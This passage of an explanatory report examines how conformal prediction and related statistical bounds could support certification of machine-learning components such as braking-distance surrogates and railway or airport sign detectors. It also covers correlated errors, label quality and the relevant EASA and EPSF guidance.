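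$$P\big(\hat f(X) \ge f(X)\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

for inputs $X$ drawn from a stated distribution.

Their method adds a constant $t$ to every estimate. They choose the smallest $t$ that removes all underestimates from a calibration set. If the score is $f(x) - \hat f(x)$, this $t$ is the largest calibration score. A Bernstein-type inequality then bounds the true rate of underestimates by the observed rate plus a small remainder. Their version of the inequality holds for every $t$ at once, so they can choose $t$ after seeing the data.

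Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, used 544,000 samples for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. Without the shift, networks trained with two standard losses underestimated the distance more than half the time. With the shift, the observed rate of underestimation on the test set was at most $10^{-5}$, and the proven rate, with $\delta = 10^{-9}$, was at most $4 \times 10^{-4}$. The formula for the largest score gives a tighter bound, about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, from the same sample size.

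The shift made the predictions much less accurate. The mean squared error had been below 6 for the two standard losses, and after the shift it was between 94 and 142. The lowest value came from a new loss function that accounts for the later shift during training. Ducoffe also describes a network that provably never underestimates braking distance, assuming that this distance can only rise with inputs such as speed. Its root-mean-square error was 445.7, against 3.3 for an ordinary network.

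A proven rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ allows one underestimate in 2,500 landings, if each landing uses one estimate. That is far above one in a billion, but more computing could narrow the gap, because engineers can use the reference model to label as many inputs as they want. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$, a bound of $10^{-9}$ would take about 21 billion runs.

Choosing the input distribution is a harder problem. If the engineers sampled evenly from the whole range of speeds, weights and runway conditions, all the underestimates could still lie in one small part of that range. An aircraft that regularly lands in those conditions would then get an estimate that is too short every time. The bound also covers only the difference between the surrogate and the physics model, so it doesn't account for any error in the physics model itself.

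### Combining frames

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) examined a railway and a car example of perception tasks, where people have to supply the labels. They found that machine learning performance fell far short of what safety objectives require. The railway example is the signal-reading chain to which Andéol and colleagues later applied conformal prediction. Alecu and colleagues discuss five ways to reduce the error rate: using several different models, monitoring, letting a classifier refuse to answer, conformal prediction, and temporal redundancy (combining successive images).

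Pai's calculation for a taxiing aircraft shows how much temporal redundancy could achieve. The system uses a camera to detect the no-entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, and alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches one. The pilots already watch for these signs, so losing the alert counts as a minor failure. A fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, allots $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. Pai assumes two signs per flight and halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

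The detector examines twelve images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six. The system therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of what the target allows. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image, which is no stricter than the level in the railway trials. Using Hoeffding's inequality with a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and $\delta = 10^{-3}$, Pai calculates that the team needs 26,393 independent samples to check the miss rate on test data.

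The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxis at 30 knots with a detection range of 85 metres, a reaction time of three seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². To stop at the sign, it has about 1.2 seconds for all twelve images. Fog or glare in the first image will still be present in the last, so the errors would be correlated.

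Suppose 5% of taxi operations take place in fog and the detector has the same miss rates as the signal detector in the earlier fog example, 8% in clear weather and 48% in fog, which average 10%. Even if the images are independent within each kind of weather, the vote now fails in 33% of foggy operations and 0.001% of clear ones:

$$0.05 \times 0.334 + 0.95 \times 0.000012 \approx 0.017.$$

That is over 300 times the figure for independent images and 84 times the target. A test on images pooled from many operations would measure the same 10% miss rate in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

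The team can avoid the assumption by treating each taxi operation as one example and recording whether the vote succeeded. About 15,000 independent operations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The team can also calibrate a conformal margin on whole operations, scoring each one by the smallest margin at which six of the twelve boxes contain the sign.

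Requiring fewer detections would reduce missed signs but cause more false alarms. If one detection in twelve were enough, a single false detection could trigger an alert, and a false-detection rate of one in a thousand would produce up to 36 alerts an hour at ten images a second. Pai leaves out false alarms by assuming that nothing else in the scene could be mistaken for a no-entry sign.

### Redundant sensors and models

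If three sensors each miss one obstacle in a thousand and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same obstacle once in a billion. But heavy snow could blind all three at once. If that happened for one obstacle in 100,000, all three would miss the same obstacle at least ten thousand times as often as under independence.

Weaker dependence also does damage. For two sensors with the same miss rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

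$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each sensor has a miss rate of $p = 10^{-3}$ and their misses are independent, both miss at a rate of $10^{-6}$. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the joint rate is about $10^{-4}$, so the second sensor reduces the miss rate by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Even $\rho = 0.001$ doubles the joint rate compared with independence.

Data can reveal strong dependence but not rule out weak dependence. In a million pairs of readings, independent sensors would both miss once on average. With $\rho = 0.1$ they would both miss about 101 times, which would be easy to detect. With $\rho = 0.001$ they would both miss about twice, and no test could reliably distinguish that from once. An applicant who multiplies two small probabilities must therefore argue for independence on engineering grounds, for instance that a camera and a radar fail for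 different physical reasons. The argument is much weaker for two networks trained on the same photographs, because both may lack examples of the same rare scene.

If the system acts only when the prediction set contains exactly one label, the share of all images on which it acts wrongly is at most $\alpha$, because in each of those cases the set misses the true label. This bound doesn't require errors to be independent. Among the images on which the system acts, the error rate can be higher, up to $2\alpha$ if it acts on half of all images. For the other half, the train needs a safe response, such as slowing down, so this rule reduces dangerous errors but causes delays.

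### Leaving safety to a conventional checker

The model's error rate matters less if another component can catch its mistakes. In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), CLEARSY, a French rail-safety company with a commercial interest in the idea, proposes pairing the model with an independent safety controller. The model might report from an image that the track is clear, and the controller would check the geometry of the detected path, including its gauge, its curvature and whether the rails are parallel. CLEARSY argues that safety then depends only on the controller.

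With 36 misses an hour and a target of $10^{-9}$, the controller may let through only one wrong answer in 36 billion. To achieve that, it has to establish that each answer is right, or at least safe to act on, and not merely plausible. It must do so using rules that engineers can verify as they would those of any other program. This suits tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, the controller can check two rails detected in an image against the known gauge, but it has no similar rule for checking whether a distant light is red.

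Missed objects are hard to catch because the model outputs nothing for the controller to check. On a railway, a map of signal positions could help. If the map shows a signal ahead and the detector finds none, the train brakes. The safety case would then depend on the map and the train's position estimate, and $\alpha$ would mainly determine how often the train brakes unnecessarily. Conformal prediction is well suited to limiting unnecessary braking, because an error rate of one in a thousand is useful for planning a timetable.

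### Giving the model a less critical role

Pai's target is achievable because the system only assists pilots who are watching for the signs themselves. EPSF likewise distinguishes a model that informs a human operator, such as one that detects cracks in rails and suggests maintenance, from one that acts directly on safety. The operator must have other means of checking what the model reports. However, EPSF assumes that the operator can't catch a false negative, because there is no report to check. A person therefore protects against false negatives only if they keep looking independently.

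Drivers may look less carefully once they have an alert system. Suppose a driver misses one signal in 10,000 without assistance, and an alert catches 90% of those. The combined miss rate is one in 100,000. If the driver comes to rely on the alert and misses 20 in 10,000, the combined rate is two in 10,000, twice the rate without the alert. This calculation assumes that the detector does as well on the signals the driver misses as on the rest, which is doubtful in fog. EPSF recommends training operators in the model's limits and reminding them that it is fallible.

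An applicant who wants the model to replace the driver could use the rule that allows a less strict target if existing safety is maintained. If drivers miss one signal in 100,000, a trial in which the system reads about 300,000 signals without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A railway could carry out a trial that large. The trial would have to include fog, night and snow in the proportions that drivers meet, and the applicant would need a reliable figure for the drivers' error rate.

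## What a certifier can and cannot conclude from a conformal bound

An applicant who puts a conformal bound in a safety case still has to connect it to the claim that the system is safe. For the railway signal detector, the whole argument might go like this:

1. The calibration images represent the operational domain.
2. The boxes that annotators drew on those images are right.
3. The team fixed the model and the calibration procedure before using the calibration images.
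4. Therefore, the detector's miss rate in operation is at most $\alpha$.
5. The loss function counts every error that could lead to the hazard.
6. An error level of $\alpha$ is low enough for the safety target.
7. The rest of the system can tolerate misses at that rate.
8. Therefore, the system is acceptably safe.

The conformal theorem proves step 4 from steps 1 to 3, either on average over calibration sets or, in the stricter version, with confidence $1-\delta$. It proves only step 4, so the applicant needs other evidence for the rest of the list.

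### Representative data and correct labels

Engineers often define an operational domain by the conditions it allows, such as speeds up to 160 km/h, day or night, fog included. Exchangeability also depends on how often each condition occurs. A calibration set with 5% fog and a railway line with fog 40% of the time both fit a domain that allows fog, but the coverage of the detector in the earlier fog example would drop from 90% to 76%. The applicant has to write frequencies into the domain or calibrate separately for each condition.

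To support the claim that the data are representative, the team could record where, when and with which camera it took each image, and compare this information with independent records of traffic and weather. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA lists errors that applicants should look for in their data, including bias from using different cameras in development and operation, and errors from collecting data from a single source. The railway images all came from one YouTube channel, so an assessor would have reason to ask about both problems.

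Software can help assess whether a dataset is complete and representative, but it can't finish the assessment. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on two years of research for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, then tested the most promising assessment methods on aviation data. None could isolate even some of those factors. The consortium calls the information from these methods "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis.

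A certifier needs separate evidence that the labels are accurate. If annotators make the same mistake on every image, the theorem still holds, but for their boxes rather than the real signals. For example, if they draw every box two pixels too tight on each side, the margin will be two pixels too small, and test images labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the error. If an audit shows that no box is off by more than two pixels, the team can add two pixels to the margin to recover the guarantee for the real signals.

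Occasional gross errors in the labels matter more when the error level $\alpha$ is low. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the real miss rate can be as high as $\alpha + \eta$. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and two wrong labels in a thousand, the limit triples to 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that at most one label in a thousand is wrong, auditors would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. They would also need to check the labels against something more reliable than a second look at the same image, such as a surveyed map of signal positions.

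### A model fixed before calibration

An assessor can check this premise from documents. The team could file a dated protocol that names the model file, the nonconformity score, the filters and the error level, and keep a log of everyone who opened the calibration images. Better still, an independent party could hold the labels and return only the scores.

EASA already expects similar discipline with test data. Applicants should be able to trace every dataset to its source and reproduce each processing step. EASA also warns that a team may need a new, independent test set if it tries to improve a model after poor test results. The same applies to a calibration set, because repeated recalibration on the same images is unsafe.

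The team must also calibrate the version of the model that it will install. Engineers often compress a network before installing it, for example by removing some parameters or storing them with fewer digits. EASA asks applicants to verify that such conversions haven't harmed the model's properties. For a conformal bound, the simplest solution is to run the calibration images through the converted model on the hardware it will use in service.

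### A loss that matches the hazard, and a system that tolerates misses

Box-wise calibration doesn't count a signal that the detector never found as a miss, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the loss count every dangerous error. The applicant needs a hazard analysis that lists the ways a wrong output could cause harm, and must then check whether the loss counts each one.

A more lenient loss makes it easier to reach a low error level. Andéol and colleagues think that requiring a box to cover the whole signal may be too strict, and that covering a substantial part may be enough in practice. They recommend more lenient losses to industry as a way to reach much lower values of $\alpha$. But if the loss accepts a box that contains 80% of a signal, someone has to show that the next stage can still read the signal when the missing fifth includes the lit lamp. The team could test this by giving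 the next stage crops that only just satisfy the loss.

The theorem holds for any $\alpha$ the data can support, so the choice of a low enough value has to come from the safety assessment. The railway trials used 10% and the runway study used 30%. For functions whose failure could be catastrophic, the usual targets would require a far lower $\alpha$ unless other parts of the system catch nearly every miss.

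Engineers can test the system's tolerance by injecting misses and watching how the train responds. Because the bound limits only an average, the test should include the worst patterns that the average allows. For a camera that takes ten images a second, eight hours a day, an error level of one in a thousand permits about 2,000 misses a week. If they all came in a row one foggy morning, the system would locate no signal for nearly three and a half minutes.

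An assessor's doubts about the premises can also outweigh the statistical uncertainty. Suppose the assessor thinks each of three problems has a 2% chance of being present: the data are unrepresentative, the labels are wrong by more than the margin allows, or someone tuned the model on the calibration images. The chance that the miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ could then be as high as $6\% + \delta$. Reducing $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers that limit only from 6.1% to just over 6%, so the applicant would do better to spend the money on auditing the labels.

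### What EASA asks for

Under the heading of learning assurance, EASA asks in the concept paper for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". These limit the difference between the error seen in development, $E_{\text{in}}$, and the error in operation, $E_{\text{out}}$:

$$P\big(|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta.$$

EASA therefore accepts, at least in draft guidance, that evidence about a learned model can be statistical. Its example is a bound from statistical learning theory, similar to the one in DEEL's white paper. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it says applicants with a large test set in addition to the training data can obtain bounds during testing that don't depend on the model's complexity.

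The guidance on this objective doesn't mention conformal prediction, but the stricter version of the method gives a statement of nearly the same form. With 1,000 calibration images and the 913th smallest score as the margin, the team observes a miss rate of 8.7% and can state with 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 10%. In EASA's notation, $\varepsilon$ is 1.3 percentage points and $\delta$ is 0.1, but the bound is one-sided and $E_{\text{in}}$ comes from calibration data instead of training data. An applicant would need EASA to accept both differences. Ordinary marginal coverage has no $\delta$, so it doesn't fit the formula.

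EASA also wants applicants to verify their bounds on the test set, which is hard at low error levels. If the bound on the miss rate is one in a thousand, a detector that just meets it should produce about ten misses on 10,000 independent test images, and up to 17 would be unsurprising. A detector whose real miss rate is 50% above the bound would still produce 17 or fewer misses about three times in four.

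The test set should ideally consist of real data, supplemented by synthetic data. A runway detector tested only on generated images would not meet that standard. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models such as the braking-distance network, whose test data may all come from the reference model. The applicant must then document the reference model's accuracy and deal with the extra uncertainty that the surrogate adds. These requirements cover the error in the physics model itself, which the conformal bound leaves out.

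Two other objectives affect how an applicant could use conformal prediction. EASA wants the system to indicate its confidence in its output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty. The size of a prediction set can serve as that indication only if test data show how often sets of each size are wrong. Applicants must also confirm that the system doesn't learn online, because EASA will not accept online learning at this stage. A fixed margin meets that condition. Adaptive conformal inference leaves the network unchanged but adjusts the margin after each outcome, and an applicant might struggle to convince EASA that this isn't online learning.

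The MLEAP Consortium tested several generalisation bounds and found them precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. It therefore recommends supplementing the bounds with other quantitative analyses, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios and "conformal prediction techniques". The report's summary gives no procedure or acceptable error level for conformal prediction. The report also carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinion, so an applicant can't cite it as EASA's acceptance of the method.

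### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 would turn parts of this guidance into rules. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act and are expected to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

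On 3 June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to notice a missed runway or sign, the applicant has to find another way to catch the error or achieve a much lower error level.

EASA's most recent account of its approach is a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) suggests that an authority could ask an applicant how the team selected and labelled its data, how it verified that the model generalises, and how it will detect drift in the data after deployment. These questions correspond closely to the premises of the conformal argument, but the paper doesn't mention conformal prediction or prescribe any statistical method. EASA also says that an AI-based tool used by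 an aviation organisation may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A conformal bound would then be useful mainly for estimating how much work the verification will involve.

The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, are preparing a joint standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. The standard, designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still forthcoming in 2025. Its planned scope runs from data management and model design to verification and certification. As a process standard, it will mainly describe the activities a team must carry out, so it may leave the choice of statistical method to the applicant and the authority.

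For French railways, EPSF's non-binding 2023 discussion note in effect calls for statistical bounds, because EPSF asks for a maximum probability for each hazardous output and a statistically significant number of tests. An applicant would therefore need a separate conformal bound for each hazardous output rather than a single bound on all misses together.

### Whether the bound adds anything to an ordinary test

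A certifier may not need a conformal bound if EASA wants a test on separate data anyway. Suppose engineers guess a margin of 20 pixels, test it on 1,000 new images and count 87 misses. Using the same binomial calculation that sets the stricter conformal margin, they can state with 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%. Their claim doesn't need the conformal theorem, but it relies on the same assumption that future images will resemble the ones tested.

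Conformal calibration is more useful for choosing the margin. A guess of 20 pixels could fail the test, or pass it while making every box far larger than necessary. Calibration finds a margin close to the smallest that is sufficient, and it lets the team estimate its chance of passing. Suppose the team has 1,000 calibration images and must then pass the test with at most 87 misses in 1,000. If it calibrates at an error level of 10%, it will pass less than one time in five, but at 7% it will pass more than nine times in ten.

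The certifier can rely on the test even if the team broke the rules during calibration, as long as the team had no access to the test images. The test is therefore better evidence when there are enough labelled data for both calibration and testing. When data are scarce, the conformal bound has an advantage, because the same images can both set the margin and support a claim about it.

### The case for the method

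An assessor can check a conformal calibration with a spreadsheet. Given the list of scores, the assessor can sort them, find the 913th and compare it with the declared margin in a minute. The check doesn't require the network's parameters, so it works on a model from an outside supplier, and works the same way after the supplier replaces the model. The guarantee holds for finite samples, and a thousand calibration images are enough to support a 10% error level.

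Buyers can also use the method to compare models fairly. Andéol and colleagues point out that the size of the margin measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so an operator can compare several detectors against its own requirements. The operator has to choose the loss carefully, though, because YOLOv5m's ranking depended on whether the loss counted missed signals.

Designers of the next stage also learn how large a crop to expect. A detector that needs a 60-pixel margin may be unusable for reading a distant signal, and it is better to discover this before building the rest of the system.

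These are good reasons for engineers to use the method, but weaker reasons to certify a system. An assessor can easily check the calculation, but it is the part of the argument least likely to be wrong. A precise figure such as 99.9% could even make a weak safety case seem stronger than it is if readers overlook the assumptions behind the figure.

### The case against it

The most serious objection is that the guarantee depends on an assumption about future data. All statistical evidence does, including the failure rate of an electrical relay, but engineers understand how relays wear out and can speed up the wear in a laboratory. No comparable theory predicts how a new line will appear in camera images. Andéol and colleagues accept that the assumptions will have to change for long-term deployment, to account for continuous streams of data. An applicant can make the assumption safer with operating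 limits and monitoring, but would have to do the same for an ordinary test result. The objection therefore applies to statistical evidence about learned models in general, and gives no reason to prefer another statistical method.

A second objection is that coverage is only an average. The MLEAP Consortium makes the same point about accuracy, noting that a team with 95% accuracy still has to ask how the other 5% of cases are distributed. A certifier could name the conditions that matter and require a separate bound for each. This works well for known difficulties such as fog or night, but it takes a lot of data. At an error level of one in a thousand with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, ten conditions would need about 167,000 independent examples in total if the second-largest score set each margin. Separate bounds also offer no protection in a condition that nobody thought to name.

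The third objection is that the error levels achieved so far are too high. The theorem allows a lower $\alpha$, and the braking-distance network shows that a proven rate of a few in ten thousand is possible when a computer supplies the labels. For images, lower rates depend on better detectors and much larger datasets. Andéol and colleagues conclude from their railway trials that "it is improbable that conformal prediction alone can achieve sufficiently low-risk levels". They call for larger datasets, better models, conformal methods designed for the task and cooperation with domain experts.

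Zouzou and colleagues are more optimistic in their runway study, describing their results as "paving the way for certification of ML system in the aerospace domain". Léo Andéol, a doctoral researcher at SNCF when the railway study appeared, co-wrote both papers. The two statements are compatible, because a method that is insufficient alone can still be a useful part of a safety case. But the runway results support only a modest version of the claim, since they show that engineers can reach a chosen coverage on held-out images at a 30% error level, not that a landing system on a real aircraft could rely on that coverage.

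Neither study reports a certified system that relies on a conformal bound, and both treat certification as a future goal. Manufacturers rarely publish their certification files, so an authority may have accepted such a bound without any public record of it. Without a published French precedent to cite, a new applicant would have to agree with the certifier beforehand on what the bound is supposed to show.
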